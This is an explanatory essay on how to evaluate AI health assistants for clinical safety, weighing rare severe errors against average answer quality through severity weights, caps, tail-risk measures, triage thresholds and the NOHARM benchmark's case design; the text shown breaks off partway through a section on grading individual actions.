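# Evaluating AI health assistants for clinical safety: weighing rare severe errors against average quality

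## What AI health assistants do and how their errors harm patients

An AI health assistant uses a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to give medical information or advice to patients or clinicians. People ask these assistants what a rash might be, whether two drugs are safe to take together, what a blood result means and whether a pain needs urgent care. Most of the answers are good, but a few could kill or permanently injure someone who followed them. Evaluating an assistant for clinical safety means finding out how often it gives such dangerous answers and deciding how heavily to weigh them against the good ones.

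### Who reads the answer and who acts on it

For safety, the main difference between these tools is who, if anyone, reviews an answer before it reaches the patient. Nobody reviews a general chatbot's answers, so the patient reads the reply and decides what to do. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions, on topics that include symptoms, exercise habits and insurance paperwork. A month later, the company began letting US users connect their medical records so that answers can draw on their own history, as *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes.

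*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found similar rates a few months earlier, when 32% had used AI for health advice in the past year and 16% had used it to help decide whether to seek care. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over, the age group with the most serious illness.

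Consultation tools serve clinicians instead. A doctor or nurse practitioner describes a case or asks about a treatment, reads the answer and decides whether to act on it, so a trained person has a chance to notice a mistake. OpenEvidence, a US platform that answers clinical questions with citations to medical sources, has the best usage data. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and clinicians in the study sent it 270 million queries over that time. About half the queries concerned clinical decisions, and treatment came up far more than diagnosis. Clinicians also often asked about fields outside their own, where they are least able to catch a wrong answer. The French-language medical site iamedicale, in *OpenEvidence* (2026), puts the share of such questions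 at 35% to 88%, depending on the specialty. It adds that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and that the study measured use, not accuracy or patient outcomes.

In a third arrangement, the assistant interviews the patient and passes the case to a doctor, who decides what to do. The assistant asks about symptoms, past illnesses and medicines, writes up the history, and sometimes suggests a diagnosis or plan. The dangerous mistake here may be failing to ask a question. A doctor who reads a tidy summary that doesn't mention chest pain may not be able to tell whether the patient denied having it or was never asked.

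### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), a guide for doctors in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*, describes this process as essentially predicting probable text. The basic procedure does not look up facts or check the finished advice. The model gives correct medical advice to the extent that its training has made correct continuations likely.

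The model's choice of words usually involves some chance, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe (together they raise the risk of bleeding). For illustration, say the model has a 98% chance of opening in a way that leads to a warning and a 2% chance of opening with something like "Yes, for a few days". About one person in fifty would get the second kind of opening, and the rest of the answer would build on it. A tester who asks only once will probably see nothing wrong.

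Context changes answers too. The model's input includes the earlier conversation and any stored details about the user, so two people who type the same words may send it quite different text. Even irrelevant details can affect the answer. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test built from 100 cases modelled on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that should not change the right advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. Every model did worse on the altered versions. The model itself also changes. OpenAI released one default-speed model to free ChatGPT users in March 2026 and its successor in May, so the same question asked in April and June could go to two different models.

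Retrieval is the usual remedy for a model's unreliable memory. Before answering, the system searches medical articles or guidelines and adds what it finds to the model's input, so the model can work from a current source. In the test by Wu and colleagues, four clinical tools with retrieval had the lowest rates of potentially severe error, and the irrelevant changes hurt their performance less than that of general models. But the ranking is disputed. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, describes the dispute over another study, in which general models outperformed OpenEvidence on benchmarks. Even with retrieval, the model still has to interpret the source. The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* found only eleven studies of that tool. They reported no invented citations, but they did report errors of interpretation where the citation was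 accurate. A clinician who checks only that the cited article exists would miss these errors.

### Kinds of error and degrees of harm

An assistant makes an error of commission when it recommends an action that does more harm than good, and an error of omission when it leaves out an action the patient needs. Wu and colleagues illustrate both with a simple urinary tract infection. Good advice includes a urine test, a standard first-line antibiotic and an explanation of when to come back. An assistant commits an error of commission if it recommends opioids for the pain. It makes an error of omission if it recommends the right antibiotic but doesn't mention that fever or back pain could mean the infection has reached the kidneys.

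Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in their test. This share is probably somewhat inflated because the automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Omissions still deserve particular attention because they are hard for a reader to notice. Unlike a drug that the answer names, a missing warning gives the patient nothing to look up.

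Errors about urgency are called under-triage and over-triage. Under-triage is advice to seek less urgent care than the patient needs, such as telling a man with crushing chest pressure and a cold sweat to book an appointment this week. Over-triage is advice to seek more urgent care than the patient needs, such as sending someone with an ordinary cold to the emergency department. Over-triage is generally less dangerous, but it costs money, takes time, exposes people to tests they don't need, and can lead them to ignore the next warning. These categories overlap with errors of omission and commission. Under-triage usually omits a referral, and Wu and colleagues count an emergency referral for the simple urinary infection as an inappropriate action, which makes it both over-triage and an error of commission.

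Errors also differ in how much harm they could do. Wu and colleagues graded them as mild, moderate or severe, using definitions from the World Health Organization's classification for patient safety. Roughly, mild harm passes with little or no treatment, moderate harm needs extra treatment or a longer hospital stay, and severe harm threatens life or leaves major lasting damage. The same advice can cause harm of any grade. Someone who takes ibuprofen every day for backache on an assistant's advice may get an upset stomach, develop a bleeding ulcer that needs hospital treatment or, if their kidneys were already failing, need dialysis for life. An evaluator therefore has to consider the patient an answer was meant for when grading it.

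A severe error is an answer that could lead to death or serious lasting injury if someone followed it. This grade is based on potential harm, so an answer can receive it without hurting anyone.

### From a wrong answer to an injured patient

Four things have to happen before a wrong answer injures a patient. The assistant gives the answer, someone believes it, someone acts on it, and nobody corrects the mistake in time. The chance of injury from one question is therefore a product:

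P(injury) = P(harmful answer) × P(believed) × P(acted on) × P(not corrected in time)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Guardrails (automatic checks that block or change an answer) and human review (a clinician's check before anyone acts on it) are both attempts to break this chain early.

Surveys give a rough idea of the later steps for patients, but they cover AI health advice in general, and people may treat a dangerous answer differently from a harmless one. The results on belief seem to conflict. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trust it at least "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a late 2025 Gallup survey in which only 33% of recent users trusted such information and 34% distrusted it. Much of the gap may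 come from the answer choices, since another 33% in the Gallup survey picked a neutral option and "a fair amount" is a mild form of trust.

People act on the advice without full confidence in it. In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a doctor or other provider in the past 30 days because of what an AI tool told them. Some of those visits were surely unnecessary, but the survey doesn't show which ones mattered. It also found that 11% had received advice they believed was unsafe. That figure leaves out errors that users mistook for good advice, which they are more likely to act on.

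KFF found that 58% of people who used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider, who might have caught errors in the advice. About one in five users said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for turning to AI, and nearly as many cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. An assistant may help these people most, because they might otherwise get no care, but they are also the least likely to have a doctor catch its mistakes.

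With a consultation tool, the clinician is the one who believes the answer and acts on it. The risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Wu and colleagues point out that high accuracy can make this bias worse, because a clinician who has seen a hundred good answers has less reason to check the next one.

### The bromide case

One published case shows how a chatbot's advice can lead to injury, and how hard it is to establish the chatbot's part in it. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department afraid that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common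 in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. His blood held 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range.

The man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. When he reached the hospital, he at first said he took no medicines or supplements, which must have made the cause harder to find. He spent three weeks there, recovered, and was still well two weeks after he left.

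The doctors never saw the conversation. The patient told them he had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, and they suspect the answer concerned another purpose, such as cleaning. They infer from the dates that he used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide. It noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This retest makes the man's account plausible, but it can't show what he asked, what he read, or whether he missed or ignored a warning. He was also running an experiment he had designed himself, while already on a very restricted diet, and might have found bromide without ChatGPT.

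If the reply he saw resembled the one the doctors got, its main fault was that it didn't say nobody should eat bromide. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI, when asked about the case, cited its terms, which say its services are not for diagnosing or treating any condition. Those terms may affect who is liable, but they do little for a patient who has already read the answer.

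Newer systems seem to handle this question better. Illingworth put it to four chatbots for an October 2026 article, *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*. None repeated the bromide error, though Illingworth found that the answers left things out. The test was small and informal, and the question had by then been in the news for over a year. The single bromide case also can't be used to estimate how often such harm occurs, because we don't know how many people asked something similar and came to no harm.

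### What an average does with a severe error

The figures developers publish mostly describe typical answers. OpenAI reports that physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above physician-written ones in a comparison of 3,500 responses, and that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. Both results are good news for the ordinary user, but the second measure counts a response that gets the year of a drug's approval wrong the same as one that gets its maximum dose wrong.

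An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. A clinic group handles 100,000 patient questions a year and must choose between two assistants, A and B. Its evaluators score answers from 0 to 100 and take the mean, which is the assistant's average quality. A's ordinary answers earn 92 points and B's earn 90. One answer in 1,000 from A is a severe error, against one in 10,000 from B, and a severe error scores 0. The means are

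A: 0.999 × 92 ≈ 91.9

B: 0.9999 × 90 ≈ 90.0

and A wins by almost two points. Over a year, A would also give about 100 severe errors and B about 10. If A's developer replaced every one of those errors with an ordinary answer, A's mean would rise by less than a tenth of a point. The harm that comes from the rare worst answers, known as tail risk, barely registers in the score.

A mean weights every lost point equally, so a severe error that loses A 92 points lowers its average as much as 92 answers that each lose one point for clumsy wording. Treating a missed heart attack as worse than 92 clumsily worded answers requires a severity weight, which sets how many mild errors one more serious error counts for.

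## Deciding how much a rare severe error should count

The severity weight is a judgement about how bad different harms are for patients, so the clinic group can't derive it from test results. The group should set the weight before testing starts, because a team that has already seen how A and B score can usually find a reasonable-looking weight that makes its favourite win.

### What to fix before testing

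The intended use determines which errors can occur. Suppose the clinic wants an assistant that answers adults' questions about their own symptoms and medicines between appointments and tells them when to seek care. An answer about a child's fever falls outside that use, but the clinic should probably still count it, since parents will ask anyway.

The clinic also has to specify who the users are, because a severe error does more damage when nobody catches it. If the clinic considers one lasting injury as bad as 1,000 mild errors, and one severe error in 20 leads to such an injury, a severe error should count as much as 50 mild ones. If one in 10 does, it should count as much as 100. A is the better choice at a weight of 50 and B at 100, so the choice can depend on how patients behave. A weight that suits doctors may therefore be too low for patients who read the answers alone.

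The comparator is what the patient would get without the assistant. Here it might be a nurse who calls back the next day, a web search or nothing. An evaluator needs the comparator to judge whether A or B improves on what patients have now, but not to judge which of the two does less harm.

Last, the clinic needs a written list of the outcomes that count as severe. The definition "death or serious lasting injury" leaves borderline cases, such as a stroke patient who walks normally again after six months, and doesn't specify how likely the outcome has to be. Almost any omission could kill somebody, so graders need a limit, such as counting only harm that could plausibly happen to the patient in the question.

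### Four rules for combining quality and harm

Suppose reviewers now grade each answer as good, a mild error, or a severe error. A gives 90% good answers, 9.9% mild errors, and 0.1% severe errors. B gives 85% good answers, 14.99% mild errors, and 0.01% severe errors. A good answer does no harm, a mild error does 1 unit of harm, and a severe error does w units, where w is the severity weight.

The simplest rule is to choose the assistant with the lowest total expected harm per answer:

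H = (rate of mild errors × 1) + (rate of severe errors × w)

At a weight of 24 this gives

A: 0.099 + 0.001 × 24 = 0.123

B: 0.1499 + 0.0001 × 24 ≈ 0.152

and A does less harm. The 24 comes from the 1:8:24 scale for mild, moderate and severe errors that Wu and colleagues chose because it kept their ranking of models stable, so it carries no claim about how bad the harms are. Over 100,000 questions, A makes 5,090 fewer mild errors than B and 90 more severe ones. Dividing one by the other gives the weight at which the choice flips, about 57. Someone who picks A is accepting one more severe error for every 57 mild errors avoided. Whether that is tolerable depends on the mild errors. It looks terrible if a typical one is a missing reminder to drink water, and less so if it is a night of avoidable pain.

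This rule needs the rate of each grade of error, and a single error rate is no substitute. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a test of 21 openly downloadable models on 10,000 queries, borrows a formula from the study of earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

where N(m) is the number of errors of severity m or more. A small b means that errors thin out slowly as severity rises. Two of the models had almost the same error rate, about 59%, but their values of b differed by 0.47. With each step up the severity scale, the errors of one model therefore thinned out about three times as fast as those of the other.

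A cap works differently. The clinic sets a highest acceptable rate of severe errors, c, and takes the best average quality among the assistants that meet it:

maximise quality, subject to (rate of severe errors) ≤ c

If severe errors are capped at 1 in 2,000, A fails at 1 in 1,000 and B passes at 1 in 10,000. B's lower quality no longer matters because it is the only system that passes. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* reports a study that used caps. Its investigators decided before the analysis that the assistant should under-triage fewer than 5% of urgent cases and fewer than 15% of non-urgent ones, and over-triage fewer than 30%. They didn't require zero missed urgent cases because they thought that was unrealistic for a system that can't examine anyone.

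A cap has to state what it is a share of. If 1 in 100 of the clinic's questions concerns an emergency, missing 5% of emergencies comes to 1 in 2,000 of all answers. If 2 in 100 do, the same 5% comes to 1 in 1,000, and A passes. Caps also create a cliff. An assistant with 99% good answers and a severe error in every 1,900 would lose to one with 50% good answers and a severe error in every 2,100, which nobody would choose on reflection. A cap makes more sense as a backstop, in case the clinic has set its severity weight too low, than as the whole decision. (Regulators have their own tests of acceptable risk, which a clinic's cap doesn't replace.)

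Some errors seem too bad to trade against anything, and the clinic can draw up a list of them. It might include advice to eat a poison, a tenfold overdose, and telling someone with crushing chest pain to wait until morning. An assistant stays in the running only if

(number of errors of type j) = 0, for every type j on the list

Such a list is easy to explain to patients and staff. But a language model picks its words partly by chance, so a long enough test will probably produce a listed error from almost any assistant. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the assistant has a 90% chance of passing a test of 1,000 answers and less than a 1% chance of passing one of 50,000. The rule rewards developers who test less. The clinic can avoid this by fixing the number and content of the test questions in advance and giving both assistants the same ones. Even then, a pass means only that the error is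 fairly rare. We know only the rates for A and B so far, so the clinic can't use the list to choose between them until someone checks which severe errors each one makes.

The last rule comes from finance, where banks use it to measure exposure to bad days. The evaluator sorts all answers by harm, takes the worst share s and averages it. The result is the conditional value at risk:

CVaR(s) = (harm from the worst share s of answers) ÷ s

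For the worst 1%, A's figure combines 0.1% severe errors with 0.9% mild ones, and B's combines 0.01% with 0.99%:

A: (0.001 × 24 + 0.009 × 1) ÷ 0.01 = 3.3

B: (0.0001 × 24 + 0.0099 × 1) ÷ 0.01 = 1.23

B now looks much safer, and would at any severity weight above 1. A related measure, value at risk, gives only the harm at the edge of the worst share. Here that edge is a mild error for both assistants, so both have a value at risk of 1 and the measure doesn't distinguish them. *SHARP* (2026), which measures social harms from language models, uses conditional value at risk for this reason, with the worst 5% of prompts. Its formula averages every result at or above the edge. With only three grades, that would include all the mild errors, so the clinic has to average exactly the worst 1%.

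Choosing the share also determines how much severe errors matter, though less visibly. As the clinic widens the share, B's lead shrinks, and past about 12% A does better. At 100%, the rule is total expected harm. I know of no medical reason to stop at 1% or 5%.

There is some evidence that the worst answers separate models better than typical ones do. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared three models on 200 patient-style prompts and found the clearest differences among the riskiest answers. However, its score counts risky language, including "go to the emergency room", which may be exactly the right advice. Small samples are also a problem. In a test of 1,000 answers from A, the worst 1% is ten answers, and their average is 1.0 with no severe error among them, 3.3 with one and 5.6 with two. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) warns against trusting the sort of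 estimate that would fill this gap by extrapolating from milder errors. In tests for toxic language, Zhou's checks caught three kinds of false positive that would have been published after a simple analysis.

Total expected harm seems the best default because anyone can see the exchange rate and dispute it. The other rules also imply an exchange rate, but the clinic has to infer it.

### When to send a patient to emergency care

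The same trade-off arises inside a single answer. A patient describes chest tightness, and the assistant has to decide whether to send them to the emergency department. Let p be the probability that the patient needs emergency care, C_over the cost of sending someone who doesn't, and C_under the cost of failing to send someone who does. Both costs are measured against the right decision, which costs nothing extra. Then

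expected cost of sending = (1 − p) × C_over

expected cost of not sending = p × C_under

Sending is better when the first amount is smaller, which happens when p is above

p* = C_over ÷ (C_over + C_under)

This is a version of a threshold that Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought into medicine to decide when a doctor should treat a patient who may not have the disease. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, give the threshold as harm divided by the sum of harm and benefit. *The threshold model revisited* starts from the value of four outcomes: a sick patient with and without treatment, and a healthy patient with and without treatment. The harm is what a healthy patient loses through treatment, and the benefit is what a sick patient gains from it. The threshold depends only on these two differences,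 so nobody has to value each outcome separately.

| A missed emergency is as bad as | Send the patient if the chance of an emergency is above |
|---|---|
| 1 unneeded visit | 50% |
| 5 unneeded visits | 17% |
| 10 unneeded visits | 9% |
| 24 unneeded visits | 4% |
| 57 unneeded visits | 1.7% |
| 100 unneeded visits | 1% |

If the threshold is low, most of the borderline patients an assistant sends for emergency care will turn out not to have needed it. At a ratio of 24, the assistant should send someone with a 5% chance of an emergency, even though 19 out of 20 such patients won't have one. These referrals are errors only in hindsight, and an evaluator who marks each of them as a fault will push the developer towards a higher threshold than the clinic wants.

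The rule also assumes that the probabilities are right. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* states that, of 100 people with a predicted risk of x%, close to x should have the disease. If an assistant puts the risk at 2% for patients whose true risk is 6%, it will keep patients at home when the clinic meant to send them for care.

The clinic can also use the formula in reverse to find a weight. Few people can say how many wasted trips equal a missed heart attack, but a doctor can often say at what risk they would send someone in. A doctor who would do so at a 2% risk is treating a missed emergency as 49 times as bad as an unneeded visit. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* builds on this kind of intuitive weighing. Doctors may treat for malaria when it isn't very likely, because it kills quickly, but want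 near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. Their thresholds may also reflect fear of being sued, so the clinic should ask patients too.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, applied the method to language models. They asked each model how likely it was that a patient needed emergency care, asked separately what the patient should do, and worked out the ratio of weights on the two errors that best explained its decisions. Without instructions on how to weigh the errors, the models gave moderate to strong priority to avoiding missed emergencies across 1,248 versions of written cases. A model's ratio could also change with the amount of reasoning it did. A clinic that installs a model without checking its ratio therefore doesn't know how much priority the model gives to avoiding missed emergencies.

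Yamin and colleagues say there is no universally correct ratio for weighing under-triage against over-triage, since a crowded city emergency department and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different ones. In *AcuityBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest under-triage rate of the models tested but a fairly high over-triage rate, while GPT-5-mini had the lowest over-triage rate but missed urgent cases more often. Which of the two is better depends on the ratio chosen.

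Developers can try telling the model what ratio to use. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unneeded referral, the share of clear emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unneeded referrals. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed most ratios closely. Claude models moved in the right direction, but less than instructed.

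Liu and colleagues had worse results with four older and smaller models. They gave the models the records of 768 women from a diabetes dataset, with 11 ratios for weighting the two kinds of error and three ways of wording the instruction. In only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording did the answers shift correctly as each kind of error was given more weight. Usually, giving more weight to either error pushed the model's answers in the same direction. The newer models in the other study are a better guide to what a clinic would buy today, but these failures are a good reason to test whether an assistant applies the ratio in its instructions.

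### The precedent from trauma care

Ambulance crews have made this trade-off for decades when deciding whether to take injured patients to a trauma centre, a hospital equipped for the worst injuries, or to an ordinary hospital. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual US targets. Crews should miss at most 5% of seriously injured patients, and may take up to 35% of patients with minor or moderate injuries to a trauma centre unnecessarily. The first limit is stricter because missing a serious injury can be fatal. One study cited in the guideline found that seriously injured adults treated at top-level trauma centres had a 25% lower death rate after a year than those treated elsewhere.

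Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 injured patients are seriously hurt. The targets then allow 5 missed patients and 315 unneeded trips, or 63 trips for each missed patient. The severity weight depends on how many more unneeded trips the system would accept to find one more seriously injured patient. That number can't be calculated from the two totals, so the ratio of 63 can't be used as the weight.

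The targets have long been associated with the American College of Surgeons, which sets standards for trauma centres, but their present status is less clear than most citations suggest. The July 2025 revision of the College's *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires centres to review how often they over-triage and under-triage when they call out the trauma team, but the requirement gives no percentage. In its *VRC 2022 Standards Q&As*, the College tells centres to use the 2022 edition independently of earlier ones. It released a new edition in October 2026, which takes effect in October 2027.

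Researchers still use 5% as the College's benchmark for under-triage. *Undertriage of Pediatric Major Trauma at a Spanish Pediatric Trauma Center*, from October 2026, uses it too, but warns against comparing it with the paper's own figure of nearly one child in four, because that figure covers only children who reached the centre. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* reports that the Dutch Health Care Institute allows 10%. There is less agreement on the College's limit for over-triage, which the Taipei paper gives as 35% and *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* gives as 50%.

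Trauma systems miss far more seriously injured patients than the targets allow. Newgard and colleagues cite a review that found under-triage of 14% to 34%, and over-triage of 12% to 31%, which is within the 35% limit. According to the Taipei paper, no trauma system that covers a whole region meets the limits on missed patients while keeping over-triage acceptable. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: ACS' Recommendation for Trauma Patient Triage May Not Be Feasible* describes an analysis of more than 93,000 adults first seen at ordinary hospitals between 2001 and 2005, which found that getting under-triage below 5% would have taken five times as many transfers a year. Jammula, Bradburn and colleagues (2018) point out in *The magic number* that the College gives only a limited rationale for the 5% figure.

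Trauma care is a good precedent for accepting many false alarms to avoid a few missed emergencies, but its accepted rate of false alarms is a poor guide for the clinic's assistant. A crew at the scene can see a trauma patient's injuries, while the assistant has only a few typed sentences from someone who is usually not very ill. An over-triage rate of 35% across 100,000 questions could send tens of thousands of people to emergency departments.

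### Full size or a premium for risk

Saying that severe errors should "count for more" can mean two things. The first is that they should count at their full size, so if a death is as bad as 10,000 mild errors, it should weigh 10,000 times as much as one. The mean score did not do this, because a severe error could never lose more than about 92 points. Correcting that does not require risk aversion. The second is that severe errors should also carry a premium, meaning extra weight beyond their full size because the harm is rare, catastrophic or unfairly spread.

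Adding a premium for severe errors can increase total harm. If the clinic believes that 24 units is the full harm of a severe error and still picks B, it has multiplied that harm by at least 2.4. It accepts 5,090 more mild errors a year to avoid 90 severe ones, which by its own measure leaves patients worse off by 2,930 units.

Under expected utility theory, a severe error that is already weighted correctly should get no extra weight. *Rational decision making in medicine* explains that, in this theory, the rational choice is the one with the highest expected value, such as the most quality-adjusted years of life. It describes expected utility as the only known theory that satisfies all the mathematical axioms of rational choice. Some philosophers reject one of those axioms. Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), argues that a rational person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes.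 In Buchak's theory, the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome can count for less than its actual probability. If a chance of p counts as only p², the weight at which B overtakes A falls from 57 to about 50, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty about the weight itself.

The maximin rule is the extreme form of concern for the worst outcome, since it judges each option only by the worst it could bring. John Rawls defended it for the basic institutions of a society. John Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a person who followed it in ordinary life could not fly to a much better job, because the plane might crash. The rule doesn't help the clinic choose between the two assistants either, because both sometimes make severe errors and it therefore ranks them equally.

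A patient can recover from a week of bad advice about a rash, but nothing makes up for a death, which is why a death should have an enormous weight to begin with. Irreversibility is probably the most common reason for wanting to add a premium, but that would count the same loss twice. The argument works better when applied to the clinic's decision than to the patient's injury. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a choice can't be undone and more information is on the way, keeping options open has value even for someone indifferent to risk. A clinic that doesn't yet know A's true error rate therefore has a reason to start small, whatever weight it uses.

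A model can also repeat one error across many patients. A doctor who is wrong about a drug harms their own patients, while an assistant that makes the same mistake may repeat it to everyone who asks about the drug. Two assistants might each average 10 severe errors a year but differ in how those errors are spread. The first makes them independently, so it makes between 4 and 16 in most years. The second has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a fault that affects 100 patients, and otherwise makes no severe errors. The expected harm and the risk to each patient are the same for both.

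People who want to avoid disasters would choose the steady assistant, but Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that wanting to avoid many deaths at once can conflict with wanting to share risk equally. If one named person in 100 is certain to die and the rest are safe, exactly one person dies. If all 100 face a separate 1% risk, the burden is fairer, but several might die. I think repetition justifies some extra weight where a cluster of injuries would do additional damage, for example by overwhelming the local hospital. Repetition also has an advantage, because once someone notices a repeated fault, the developer can fix it for every patient at once, which nobody can do with the separate mistakes of a thousand doctors.

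A severe error can also reduce patients' trust. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that an accident can do damage far beyond its direct victims if the public takes it as a sign of worse to come. His main example is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Similarly, one widely reported death could lead patients to stop using an assistant that was helping them. The clinic can include this loss of trust in the weight it gives a severe error, without adding a premium for risk. It should then also include the trust lost through false alarms. And if people fear a death caused by software more than one caused by a missed appointment, weighting errors by that fear could lead to more deaths in total.

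The hardest argument concerns who bears the harm. With A, thousands of patients avoid a small nuisance, but about 90 more people receive an answer that could ruin their lives. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), argues that small benefits to many people cannot add up to justify a grave harm to one. In his example, a technician is receiving painful shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon says we should rescue him however many are watching. On this view, avoiding mild errors cannot justify a severe one, however many are avoided, so the figures 57 and 24 are both irrelevant.

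Alastair Norcross's *Comparing Harms* (1997) replies to earlier versions of this argument. We allow people to drive at speeds that predictably kill some of them, mostly for convenience, and few of us think this is wrong. The clinic's choice is more like driving than like the transmitter room, because nobody knows in advance who will get the severe error, and each patient might reasonably accept a slightly higher risk in exchange for better answers all year. The reply is weaker if the risks and benefits fall on different people. If A's severe errors mostly affect patients with kidney disease while its better answers mostly go to healthy patients, those with kidney disease have grounds to object even if the total harm is low. The clinic should therefore look at harm by patient group before it accepts a low total.

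Caution can also injure people, a risk these arguments leave out. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* calls the risks asymmetric, since under-triage may prevent life-saving treatment while over-triage mainly increases the use of health care. That is usually right for one patient, but across many patients over-triage adds to crowding and draws resources away from others, as *AcuityBench* notes. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* describes an app designed to be cautious, in which any "yes" to a warning question raised the urgency. The app rarely under-rated urgent patients, but it marked so many others as urgent that the investigators advised against using it alone to decide who gets in.

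Medical ethics doesn't settle the matter in favour of caution. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress treat the duty not to harm as usually stricter than the duty to help, but don't give it automatic priority. Wu and colleagues go further and define clinical safety to include preventing harm. Cass Sunstein argues more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict rule of precaution forbids every option, because every option carries risks, including doing nothing.

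Wu and colleagues say a model's errors should be judged against the alternative, and in their test doing nothing carried more potential for severe harm than any model's advice. For the clinic, the alternative is whatever its patients would do without an assistant. Suppose they would search the web and make a severe mistake on 1 question in 400, or 250 a year. A would cut that to 100. If B needed another year of work, waiting for it instead of starting with A would lead to 150 more severe errors. Now suppose they would call a nurse who makes a severe error once in 5,000 calls, or 20 a year. A would add 80 severe errors a year, and B would remove 10. The same clinic could need the nurse comparison for the hours when a nurse is on duty and the web search comparison for the rest.

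## Building test cases and grading answers by the harm they could do

The clinic group now has a severity weight and a written list of severe outcomes. To apply them to A and B, it needs a test that counts errors of each grade separately. NOHARM, the test by Wu and colleagues, does this, and a clinic could copy most of its steps for its own patients' questions.

### Turning real questions into test cases

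Wu and colleagues started with 4,356 electronic consultations from Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024. In each one, a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist about a patient, and the specialist replied after reading the chart. These questions had the gaps and side issues of ordinary practice, unlike exam questions, which usually contain everything needed to answer them and little else.

Three doctors read a random sample of cases from ten specialties and picked 149 that were detailed and clinically important enough. They changed ages, test results and other details that had no bearing on the advice, so that nobody could trace a case back to a patient. Specialists then reviewed each case and its recommended answer, and in 61% of cases they made small changes or added missing information. A case entered the test only if every specialist who reviewed it approved it. The final set has ten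 cases from each specialty. Because the doctors selected cases for clinical importance, the share of severe errors in this set isn't a valid estimate of the share among all the questions a clinic receives.

To create the altered versions, a language model proposed 20 irrelevant changes to each case, and specialists kept ten. Including the originals, there are 1,100 items. The variants test whether an assistant's advice stays the same when irrelevant details change, but ten versions of one case can't be counted as ten independent patients.

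Wu and colleagues published 30% of the cases and kept the rest private so that developers couldn't train models on the answers. To learn what cheating would look like, they gave one model the published answers and trained another on them. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the systems they compared showed that gap.

### Rating each action separately

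One NOHARM case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to the immunotherapy drug nivolumab but wanted to continue with it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and trying the drug again only where intensive care was available. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with the next infusion at a slower rate, giving protective medicines first, and checking her vital signs every 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one, but it reads as careful and well organised, so a grader who gave one mark for overall quality might well score it highly.

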